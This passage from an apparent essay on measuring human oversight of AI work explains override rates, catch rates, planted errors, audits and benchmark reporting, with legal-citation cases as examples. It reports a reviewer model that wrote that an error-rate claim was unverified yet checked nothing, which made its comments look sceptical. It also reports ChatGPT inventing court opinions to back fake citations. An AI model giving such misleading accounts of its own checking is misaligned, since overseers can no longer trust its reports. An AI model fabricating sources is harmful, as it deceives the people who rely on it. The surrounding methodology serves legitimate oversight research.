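Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice also became less sure of their first answers, even though those answers stayed about as accurate throughout. AI made people overconfident in the puzzle experiments and needlessly doubtful here, so lowering everyone's stated confidence wouldn't correct the problem.

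### Signatures with penalties behind them

Perhaps people would check more carefully, and report their checking more honestly, if they could face consequences for a false statement. Lawyers in American federal courts already can. Signing a filing certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, and a judge can punish a lawyer who hasn't.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about material invented by AI, gives a detailed account of *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal court decided in June 2023. Lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury had used ChatGPT for legal research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the man's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also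 made up. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for standing by the citations as well as for failing to check them, and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

The lawyers' second assurance was no more reliable than the first because they had gone back to the same source. Asking a reviewer "are you sure?" helps only if the reviewer then checks in a new way, such as by looking the case up in court records.

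Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little chance to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a recent Delaware case in which a local lawyer said that the brief had arrived at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors anyway. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers on the case had broken professional rules and fined the other two. A signature is useful because it records whom the court can hold to account, but it doesn't show that the person read the brief.

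Charlotin's database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that it had passed 2,000 by 17 November. Most of the cases, according to Hicks, involve people representing themselves, so the total does not show how many lawyers were careless.

Charlotin's count can't be turned into an error rate either. His database mainly includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a careful lawyer deleted before filing. The number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown, and 2,000 bad filings would be 0.2% of a million but 10% of 20,000. The growth since May could come from more use of AI, more judges and opponents checking citations, or more reports reaching Charlotin.

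Counts also depend on which cases the compiler includes. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

The cases show that people sometimes sign work that nobody checked, even when they risk penalties and the check is easy. Finding out whether a court decision exists requires a search but no legal judgement. The reviewers in TeamBench, who passed 16 of 17 sessions, had a harder job and faced no comparable penalty for mistakes.

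### What only the reviewer can say

People can report things that logs miss. In METR's follow-up trial, the records covered only the tasks that developers chose to submit. When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. Without those answers, METR could have read its small speed-ups as a sign that AI barely helped.

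Reviewers can also explain decisions that look identical from outside, such as the eye surgeons' approvals of drafts that were "not completely wrong". In TeamBench's survey, some participants blamed time pressure, which can't be inferred from session length because a short session may mean that the reviewer was rushed, bored or satisfied. These participants could be wrong about the cause, but only they can report how the review felt.

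In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds by about 3.5. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so the session may have influenced the ratings. Even so, you can't tell from a general trust score which of a reviewer's approvals were careless.

Answers about individual items are more useful because each can be compared with the outcome. The parcel company's reviewer accepted 42 of the 50 repairs without changes, and four of those 42 were wrong. If the reviewer had marked eight of the 42 as doubtful, and three of the four wrong repairs were among them, a colleague could have found most of the remaining errors by rechecking only those eight. If the doubts were no better than random, the eight would have included fewer than one wrong repair on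 average. A single statement at the end of the session, such as "I was fairly confident", would be the same in both cases.

Reasons can be compared with the work in the same way. Anyone who opens the file can check "I compared the weight limit with the tariff, and both say over 20 kg" because it's a claim about a particular line of code, but they can't test "I checked this carefully." A reviewer could still invent a reason or copy the AI's, but another person can catch a false one. METR's respondents complained of fatigue after one long survey, so asking for a long explanation of every item would probably produce worse answers.

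## What override rates and review times can prove

Few systems prompt reviewers to record their doubts or reasons for each item. Most keep only the decision and two timestamps, which are enough to calculate an override rate and a review time. These measures can rule some things out, but neither can show that the reviewer checked the work well.

### One equation with three unknowns

Suppose an AI produces N outputs and a share e of them are wrong. That makes eN wrong outputs and (1 − e)N right ones. A reviewer overrides a share c of the wrong outputs (the catch rate) and a share f of the right ones (the *false-override rate*). The total number of overrides is therefore c × eN + f × (1 − e)N, and dividing by N gives the override rate r:

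r = e·c + (1 − e)·f

For the parcel company's fifty repairs, e is 0.2, c is 0.6 and f is 2 out of 40, or 0.05. The equation gives 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, which matches the 8 overrides in 50.

A log of decisions gives only the override rate r, so many combinations of the AI's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate c and the false-override rate f fit the same log. This matters most when the AI is good, because r = f + e(c − f), and a small e means that c has little effect on r. If 3% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer needlessly changes 5% of the right ones, the override rate is 4.85% for a reviewer who catches no errors and 7.85% for one who catches them all. A reviewer who changed more correct outputs over style preferences, such as variable names, could easily produce the same three-point difference.

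Suppose two reviewers are given the same 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are wrong. Reviewer A reads them all and overrides exactly those 30, while Reviewer B overrides 30 at random without reading any. Both reviewers have an override rate of 3%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 of 30 | about 1 of 30 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 0 | about 29 |
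| Right outputs overridden | 0 | about 29 |

Because 3% of the outputs are wrong, B's 30 random picks include 0.9 wrong ones on average, and about 40% of the time they include none. If the decisions are yes/no, overriding a right answer makes it wrong, so B would lower accuracy from the AI's 97% to about 94%.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, split overrides of yes/no decisions in the same way. In their example, the AI is right on seven of ten decisions and the person follows it on seven. The final accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which seven the person follows. They also prove that when an AI beats chance, people who can't tell its right advice from its wrong advice will, on average, do no better than the AI alone.

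### What the override rate can rule out

The override rate is more useful if someone has also measured the AI's error rate on the same kind of work. Each error a reviewer catches takes an override, so the share of errors caught can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If 3% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer overrides 1%, at least two-thirds of the errors got through. The earlier reading of Claude Code's 97% approval rate used the same limit.

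If the reviewer overrides nothing, the limit is zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* turns this into a rule that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That goes a little too far, because someone can read every line without knowing enough to spot the mistakes. The rule also requires enough outputs. At an error rate of 3%, a batch of 50 has about a 22% chance of containing no errors, which would leave even a perfect reviewer with nothing to override. For a batch of 100, the chance is about 5%.

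Schoeffer and colleagues also derive an upper limit on overrides. When 3% of an AI's yes/no decisions are wrong, a reviewer who overrides more than 6% of all its decisions must make the results worse than the AI's own. At most 3% of the decisions can be corrected, so more than 3% are changed from right to wrong. The limit doesn't apply to code or prose, where an unnecessary change often does no harm.

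B's override rate equals the AI's error rate, so neither limit counts against B. The three signs of excessive reliance listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) don't count against B either. The first is accepting more of the AI's suggestions than its accuracy warrants, but B accepts 97% from an AI that is 97% accurate. The second is accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones, and the third is a similar comparison based on what the person would have decided alone. B accepts 97% of every kind of suggestion, so the rates are equal in both comparisons.

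### Telling the two reviewers apart

The easiest way to expose B is to have an expert check some of the overrides. In a sample of ten from each, all of A's will be real corrections, and most likely none of B's will be.

But a reviewer could correct the three most obvious errors, miss the other 27, and still have a perfect record on this test. The missed errors are among the approvals, so an audit has to include those too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements to detect rubber-stamping. If p is the share of audited overrides that corrected a real error and m is the share of audited approvals that were wrong, the catch rate is

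c = r·p / (r·p + (1 − r)·m)

The numerator is the share of all outputs that were errors the reviewer caught, and the denominator adds the share that were errors the reviewer missed. In the parcel example, p is 6/8 and m is 4/42, so the result is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%.

Auditing approvals takes a lot of work when errors are rare. An auditor who checked 100 of B's approvals would find about three errors, and at least one about 96% of the time. An auditor who checked 100 of A's would find none, but up to 3% of all A's approvals, or about 29 outputs, could still be wrong. The audit would therefore show only that A had caught at least about half of the errors.

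Planted errors get around this because the organiser doesn't have to search for them. A catches every one and B catches 3%.

A third way to separate them is to have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. If B does this for every case, an expert can compare B's initial answers with the correct ones and check whether B's overrides are related to those initial answers.

### How many planted errors are enough

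Suppose a reviewer catches all n planted errors. If the reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the largest miss rate that fits the result at 95% confidence. This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Planted errors, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
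| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

So a reviewer with a perfect score on ten planted errors might still miss a quarter of them in the long run.

Most reviewers miss some planted errors. If they catch a share c of n planted errors, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n). For a catch rate near 50%, a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 96 planted errors. With 30, the margin is 18 points, and a margin of 5 points takes about 384. Estimating the difference between two groups of reviewers to within 10 points takes about 192 planted errors in each group, because both catch rates are uncertain.

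If the organiser plants errors at a natural-looking rate of 3%, a test with 96 planted errors needs 3,200 items. At two minutes an item, reviewing them takes about 107 hours. A small benchmark will have to pool data from its reviewers or accept the distortion that comes from planting errors more often.

As with the TeamBench intervals, pooling reviewers' decisions makes the interval too narrow, because the formula treats one reviewer's decisions as independent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) simulated studies of time saved in which 16 workers each did 15 tasks. When the calculation treated the tasks as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. A method that recalculated the result with each worker left out in turn reached 95%. For the same reason, a catch rate based on 96 planted errors and a dozen reviewers will have a margin of error larger than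 10 points.

The catch rate also depends on which errors the organiser plants. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. If later audits show that a reviewer missed 40% of the AI's own errors but only 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the catch rate on planted errors overstates how well the reviewer catches the AI's own. This could happen because the planted errors were crude, or because the reviewer absorbed the AI's assumptions while reading its answer.

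### How much people rely on AI, and how well they choose

Recording a reviewer's first answer lets evaluators separate two faults that an override rate does not distinguish. The reviewer may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong items.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's *reliance level* as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own first answer. Cases where the two agree don't count, because nobody can tell whose answer the person followed.

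They then compare four scores. R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the first answers, whichever does better. R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information to choose between the two answers each time. M is the best score possible at the reviewer's own reliance level, and S is the score the reviewer actually gets. The shortfall from R splits into two parts:

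reliance loss = (R − M) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (M − S) / (R − R₀)

*Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong items. If the two losses add up to 1, the reviewer has lost all the benefit that combining the two sets of answers could have brought.

To apply this to A and B, suppose the 1,000 outputs are yes/no decisions and both reviewers write down the same first answers. These differ from the AI's on 100 decisions, including all 30 that the AI got wrong. The first answers are right 930 times and the AI is right 970 times, so R₀ is 970. An ideal decision-maker who could always tell which answer was right would get all 1,000. A keeps the first answer on exactly the 30 decisions where the AI is wrong. B keeps it on 30 of the 100 disagreements, picked at random, and catches about nine errors instead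 of one. Reviewer C approves every AI output.

| | A | B (on average) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when they disagreed | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Final decisions that were right | 1,000 | 958 | 970 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Followed the AI when only it was right | 70 of 70 | 49 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Kept the first answer when only it was right | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

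B relies on the AI exactly as much as A does, so all of B's loss comes from poor discrimination. That loss exceeds 1 because B's random choices make the results worse than the AI's own. C neither improves nor worsens the results. Telling C to be more sceptical might help, but B would first need to start reading.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes the measures in the last two rows instead. They are easier to calculate because they don't require an ideal decision-maker. With real data, Guo and colleagues can only estimate that ideal within a range, since nobody knows how well a perfectly rational person could have told the cases apart.

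Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt far more, so a general warning to trust it less would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

Explanations are a popular remedy with a mixed record. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 39% of the time, compared with 30% without highlighting. Highlighting made little difference to how often participants kept their own right answers (69% and 72%). In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved the overall measure of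 appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points, but they also made people follow the advice more often, and this increase did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them.

These measures can't detect an error that the reviewer would have made too, because the first answer and the AI's answer agree. For a reviewer without much expertise, that could be most of the errors, and only planted errors or an audit will reveal them. Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may stick to their first guess. Reviewers are unlikely to write fifty repairs by hand before looking at the AI's, so a benchmark could ask for first answers only on simple judgements or on a sample of items.

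### A minimum reading time

Review time alone can sometimes show that a reviewer didn't read all of an AI's output. A 1,200-word memo takes three minutes to read at 400 words a minute, which is fast for work that needs care. A reviewer who approves the memo 20 seconds after it appears hasn't read all of it in that time.

The reviewer may still have checked something useful. Twenty seconds is enough to compare the total on the last page with an invoice, and the reviewer may have read a draft before the clock started. Nine seconds on the parcel surcharge could be enough to read the two lines that changed, though probably not to find the tariff and check them against it.

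The same limit that applied to the Cigna doctors applies to a whole session of batch approvals. A reviewer who spends 40 minutes on 50 such memos can have fully read at most 13 of them.

A single minimum review time for all items would be unfair, though. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) compares a patent application of three claims and ten pages with one of fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Each counts as one item in a log. A median review time of five minutes could be ample for one set of items and impossibly short for another, so the minimum has to be based on each item's length.

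Long review times prove very little. The reviewer may have stepped away and left the browser tab open. Software can pause the timer when the tab is in the background or the mouse is still, but reviewers can scroll while thinking about something else, and they may not touch the mouse for minutes while reading carefully. Extra time also doesn't guarantee better answers, as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators showed.

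### Which evidence the reviewer opened

A record of what the reviewer opened is more informative, because a given mistake is usually visible only in a specific place. A reviewer who never opened the parcel company's tariff, and doesn't know it by heart, can't have confirmed that the surcharge starts above 20 kg.

Lijo's experiment shows how informative such a record can be, though its reviewers were AI models. A Claude Sonnet model checked short financial briefs drafted by a smaller Claude model. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's official accounts at a time, so checking every figure in a brief took nine lookups, and the software counted how many the reviewer made.

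In one part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were wrong. Reviewers who were told the true rate all checked the figures and let no errors through. Others were told that only 3% of drafts were wrong. In 29 of their 40 reviews they looked up nothing, and nine of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. A third group was also told 3%, but was instructed to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. Seven of its briefs went out with a wrong figure. In 26 of this group's 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing, so anyone relying on the written comments would have thought it was sceptical.

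Across the three groups, 36 drafts contained a planted error. In 20 of them, the reviewer looked at a line that exposed the wrong figure, and it corrected the error every time. In the other 16, it never looked at such a line and missed the error every time, so the lookup record alone would have been enough to predict every result.

For human reviewers, opening the right file won't be as closely tied to catching the mistake as it was for the model. The model only had to compare two numbers, and the mistake was obvious once it had the right line in front of it. People can open the right file and overlook the line that matters, or notice a problem and let it go, as the eye surgeon did with the advice on hair-washing. So a record of opened evidence is better at showing that a person didn't check a figure than that they did. A reviewer who never opened the only document that could confirm the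 figure almost certainly didn't check it, while opening the document shows only that they had the chance.

The number of documents a reviewer opened is a poor substitute for a record of which ones. When Lijo allowed the model only one lookup, the model caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as a random choice would have caught. A reviewer who knows where mistakes tend to occur can catch a good share of them with one lookup.

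### When quick approval makes sense

Checking costs time, and if errors are rare and cheap to fix later, a sensible reviewer may approve without looking. Let t be the minutes a check takes, and L the extra minutes an error costs if someone finds it later instead of during the review. With error rate e and catch rate c, checking pays when

e × c × L > t

Suppose 3% of outputs are wrong, and a two-minute check catches half of the errors. If each missed error wastes ten hours, a check saves nine minutes on average and is well worth doing. If each missed error wastes only half an hour, a check saves less than half a minute, and the reviewer would do better to approve the output without checking it.

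*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a more principled version of this argument by distinguishing a decision's outcome from the strategy behind it. Approving a wrong answer is always a failure when judged by outcome, but deferring was still the right strategy if the person could expect the AI to do better than they would.

A fall in review time isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. In a mathematical model of checking, Lijo considers a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to fix it, and ten hours to deal with one that escapes. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong, about 6 minutes when 3% are, and zero below roughly 0.85%.

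A reviewer who has stopped checking cannot know the error rate e. In Lijo's experiment, a full check took 27 minutes and an escaped error caused 600 minutes of trouble, so checking everything saved time only if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer needs to check about 67 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% sure that the rate is below 4.5%. Lijo had 140 such drafts, which put the rate below 2.1%, and concluded that the review could have been skipped there. But the reviewers who wrongly believed in a 3% error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused an average of 135 minutes of trouble later.

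The person who saves the two minutes by skipping review is often not the person who loses the ten hours, so someone responsible for both should decide whether to skip. Even when skipping is sensible, an honest label would be "accepted without review, based on an audited error rate".

### Reviewers who work to the metric

People who know a number is being monitored may change it without changing how they work. A reviewer who must spend three minutes on each item can leave it on the screen and answer emails. One who must override 3% of outputs can do what B did. Pressure can also discourage overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against letting overrides harm a reviewer's career where management measures throughput, since every rejected output slows the queue.

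The best protection is to judge reviewers by their catch rate minus their false-override rate, c − f, which they can't raise without checking. A reviewer who overrides at random has the same catch rate and false-override rate on average, whatever the quota. The difference is therefore 0 for B, and it would still be 0 if B rejected half of everything. For A it is 1. A test that mixes planted errors with items known to be sound measures both rates.

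Reviewers can learn to recognise planted errors, as airport security officers may do with unrealistic images of weapons, so organisers have to keep changing the errors and draw them from the AI's actual mistakes. It also helps not to set targets for override rates or review times, because targets mostly teach people to produce the right number. A sudden drop in either measure is still a good reason to audit some approvals.

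### Watching the people who check

A log of every document a person opens and every pause they take is also a detailed record of their working day. An employer that collects it to assess oversight could later use it to set pay or decide whom to dismiss. Reviewers have good reason to object, and those who feel watched may start clicking through documents just so the log records it.

Organisers can avoid much of this by collecting less. To estimate a catch rate, they need reviewers' decisions on a limited set of planted errors, but not screen recordings, keystrokes or counts of idle minutes. They can tell reviewers in advance what they record and that some items will be tests, delete the individual records after the analysis, and publish only group results. This is easier for a benchmark, whose participants can agree to the terms beforehand, than for an employer whose staff can't easily refuse.

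A group average can hide one reviewer who approves everything. This hardly matters for a benchmark, which is meant to show how people and AI work together in general. In airport security, however, one inattentive officer can let a bomb through, so measuring individuals seems reasonable.

The log can sometimes protect the reviewer by showing that the workload left too little time for proper review. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal when the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. If a manager assigns 300 memos in an eight-hour shift and each takes at least three minutes to read, the job needs at least 15 hours. If one of those memos turns out to be wrong, the reviewer who signed off on it has more reason than the manager to want the times on record.

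## What a benchmark should record and report

Organisers can protect reviewers by collecting less data, but they still need a few facts about each decision. The table lists these facts, with the entries that the parcel company's reviewer might leave after correcting the surcharge code.

| What to record | Question it answers | Entry for the surcharge repair |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw, and when | Was there time to read it? | First version of the code change, 14th item of the session, on screen at 10:02:00 |
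| Evidence opened | Could the reviewer have checked the point that mattered? | The code change and the tariff |
| Earlier judgement, if any | Did the AI's answer change the reviewer's mind? | Not requested for this item |
| Decision (approve, edit, reject or escalate) | What did the reviewer do? | Edit, at 10:06:40 |
| Difference between the proposal and the final work | Did the reviewer change the substance or only the wording? | "20 kg or more" became "over 20 kg" |
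| Reason | Can someone else check it? | "Tariff says over 20 kg" |
| Stated confidence | Does the reviewer know which decisions are doubtful? | 90% |
| Grader's result, and whether the reviewer saw it | Was the decision right, and did the reviewer reach it independently? | Fail before the edit, pass after it; reviewer saw neither |
| Later corrections | Did the decision hold up? | None after 30 days |

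Software can fill in most of this. Reviewers have to type a reason and pick a confidence level themselves, but organisers worried about reviewer fatigue can ask for those on only a random sample of items.

### Fields that are easy to get wrong

A reviewer who can't judge an item should be able to escalate it, which means passing it to someone else. Without that option, the reviewer has to guess, and the guess is logged as an ordinary approval or rejection. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (2025), a short advice piece for people who build AI products, recommends that logging continue after an AI hands a user over to a person, until the user's need is met or the session ends. It suggests logging why the handoff happened, how long the user waited, what the person did and whether they had enough context. A benchmark should track escalated items in the same way, or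 its figures will leave out the hardest cases.

A benchmark should record the reviewer's decision and the grader's result in separate fields. TeamBench's default grader fails any work that lacks the Verifier's written sign-off, however good the work is. Heng reanalysed the benchmark's released all-agent runs, which cover six models and 28 tasks. Full teams passed 35.4% of the time, and single agents with the whole specification passed 15.9%. But the single agents often didn't write the sign-off. When Heng counted work that failed only for that reason as a pass, as TeamBench's leaderboard does, the rates became 36.0% and 31.1%. This removed about three-quarters of the teams' apparent advantage, and the remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

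A benchmark should measure the difference between the AI's proposal and the final work more than once. Ortmann Lee describes users who accept an AI's output and then rewrite or delete it. If logging stops when the user clicks accept, the benchmark records a success and misses the correction. A benchmark can compare the files when the user decides and again at the end of the session. A company can also check weeks later.

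The comparison requires keeping every version that the reviewer saw, whereas Kim and colleagues re-graded only the final files.

Some systems already collect the reviewer's judgement before showing the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation first, then the tool shows the two side by side and logs what the reviewers do. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it on a single research paper and didn't test whether reviewers judged better. The physicians who classified heart sounds gained nothing from answering first, so the main reason to collect a first answer is measurement.

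An organiser should also record which tools reviewers could use. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. If reviewers do this in a benchmark, the approvals recorded as human come from a second model.

### A hundred tasks

Suppose an AI working alone solves 70 of 100 tasks. A reviewer looks at all 100 outputs, approves 95 and changes 5. Four of the changes fix wrong outputs, and one makes a correct output wrong.

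| | AI's output was right | AI's output was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved it | 69 | 26 | 95 |
| Reviewer changed it | 1 (now wrong) | 4 (now right) | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The hybrid score is 70 + 4 − 1 = 73, so the human contribution is 3 points. The catch rate is 4 of 30, or 13%, and 26 of the 95 approvals are false acceptances.

A benchmark could truthfully publish this as "73%, human-approved". But the reviewer's approval is a very weak reason to trust an output here, although the label suggests it is a good one. An output picked at random had a 70% chance of being right before the review, and an approved output has a 69 in 95 chance, or just under 73%. If the reviewer had instead caught 27 of the 30 wrong outputs and left all the right ones alone, an approved output would have had a 70 in 73 chance of being right, or 96%.

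The 3-point gain is also uncertain because it rests on five changes. If each change were equally likely to repair a wrong output or break a right one, at least four of the five would be repairs about 19% of the time, so one session like this can't establish that the reviewer improves the results.

A fuller report takes only a few lines:

> The AI alone solved 70 of 100 tasks. After one person reviewed the outputs, 73 were right. The reviewer corrected 4 of the 30 wrong outputs, approved the other 26, and broke 1 of the 70 right ones. The review took five hours, with a median of two minutes per item. The reviewer did not see the grader's results.

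A reader can then work out that each extra task solved cost 100 minutes of review, which may or may not be worth it.

To get the AI-alone score, the organiser only has to run the grader on the AI's proposals as well as on the final work. Both scores start from the same AI outputs, so a lucky or unlucky run can't create a difference between them.

That shortcut fails when the reviewer steers the agent during the task, because the agent's later proposals already reflect the reviewer's help. The organiser then needs separate runs without a person, preferably several for each task. If each of 100 tasks is run only once with a reviewer and once without, scores near 70% could easily differ by more than three points by chance.

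### What the person could do alone

The AI-alone baseline shows what the reviewer added. A *human-alone baseline*, the score people get on the same tasks without the AI, shows whether the AI helped the person. The hybrid score in the example is 73, however many tasks the reviewer would have solved alone. If the reviewer would have solved 85, having that person review the AI's work instead lowered the score by 12 points. If the reviewer would have solved 40, the AI accounts for most of the hybrid score, and the reviewer added only 3 points.

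The meta-analysis of 106 experiments that *READY or Not* cites, published by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in 2024, shows why both baselines matter. On average, people and AI together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23 standard deviations). Combinations tended to gain when people alone beat the AI and to lose when the AI alone beat the people. They also tended to lose on tasks that called for a decision and to do better on tasks that involved creating something. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved anything like a current language model, but they suggest that having a person make a yes/no decision on the work of an AI that is already better at the task is unpromising.

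People can still improve on a stronger AI's results if they work on the right items. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, and asked whether each was accurate. They built an AI checker that searched the web for evidence, and ran it 50 times on each sentence. The checker's answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. Separately, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without its help.

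The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual people averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote of about five people per sentence reached 80.6%. Jain and colleagues combined the two by keeping the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62 and using the people's vote otherwise. The combination was right on 89.3% of sentences.

The rule sent only 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. People therefore got about 30 more sentences right than the AI did, which accounts for the whole gain of 1.6 points across the full set. If Jain and colleagues had published only the overall scores, 87.7% for the AI and 80.6% for people, a reader would have concluded that people had nothing to add.

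They chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the choice of threshold can't explain the whole gain.

Jain and colleagues also tested ten ways of helping the raters with these doubtful sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. As the raters gained practice, though, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help did harm. An evaluation should therefore record each reviewer's experience, because a baseline from beginners may not apply a month later.

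In this experiment, people and the AI judged separately, and a rule determined whose answer counted. Nobody approved or corrected the AI's work, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer in a hybrid session would add two or three points.

It may not carry over to other tasks either. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar approach on questions about general knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 68.9% of the test questions right, and the human raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. Combining the two gave 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored nearly 78%. But the AI's stated confidence was about as high on those questions as elsewhere, so it couldn't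 be used to identify them.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, a lead of about one question. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, people did not do significantly better than without help. They weren't catching many of the AI's errors, though the score alone would make them look like successful reviewers.

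Those raters were members of the public, and some of them faced questions written for specialists, so a benchmark with expert reviewers could produce a different result. A human-alone baseline is useful only if it comes from the same sort of people as the reviewers. Collecting one is expensive because someone has to do the work from scratch. Organisers who can't afford it for every task can collect it for a random sample and report how uncertain the estimate is.

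### Leaving out the fast sessions

If an organiser finds many nine-second approvals and removes them before calculating the score, the mix of tasks changes, because reviewers don't rush items at random.

Suppose that in the 100-task example the reviewer approved 60 outputs within ten seconds each. These were mostly easy tasks, and the AI had solved 48 of them. The other 40 were harder, and the AI had solved 22. The reviewer made all five changes among these 40.

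| | All 100 tasks | Without the 60 fast approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid score | 73% | 62.5% |
| AI-alone score on the same tasks | 70% | 55% |
| Human contribution | 3 points | 7.5 points |
| Catch rate | 4 of 30 (13%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |

Removing the fast approvals makes the system look worse and the reviewer look better. Comparing the filtered score of 62.5% with the unfiltered AI-alone score of 70% would make the reviewer appear to have done serious harm.

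The bias can also go the other way, because a reviewer might rush the hard tasks if they seem hopeless. If the AI had solved only 36 of the 60 rushed tasks but 34 of the other 40, the hybrid score would still be 73% overall, but 92.5% without the fast approvals. An organiser who doesn't know why reviewers hurried can't predict whether excluding the fast approvals will raise or lower the score.

Medical trials have a similar problem when patients stop taking the drug. Researchers usually report the result for everyone assigned to the drug and treat the result for those who kept taking it as extra information. A benchmark can do the same by giving the full score first and the filtered score beside it, with the baseline recalculated on the same tasks. The organiser should fix the time limit before seeing any results, as Kim and colleagues did with their five-minute rule. Otherwise it's too easy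 to try several limits and publish the one that gives the best score.

Some exclusions are harmless, such as dropping items that never loaded because of a server fault. A benchmark can also limit the influence of fast workers without removing them. Jain and colleagues counted only each person's first 28 ratings, so that people who worked quickly and rated more sentences couldn't dominate the results. This kept everyone in the data, although a cap like this may understate how accurate people become with practice.

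### Buttons that change the answer

A reviewer's decision depends partly on how much work each option takes. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which action a caseworker should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training materials through freedom-of-information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting, especially when they have a backlog to clear.

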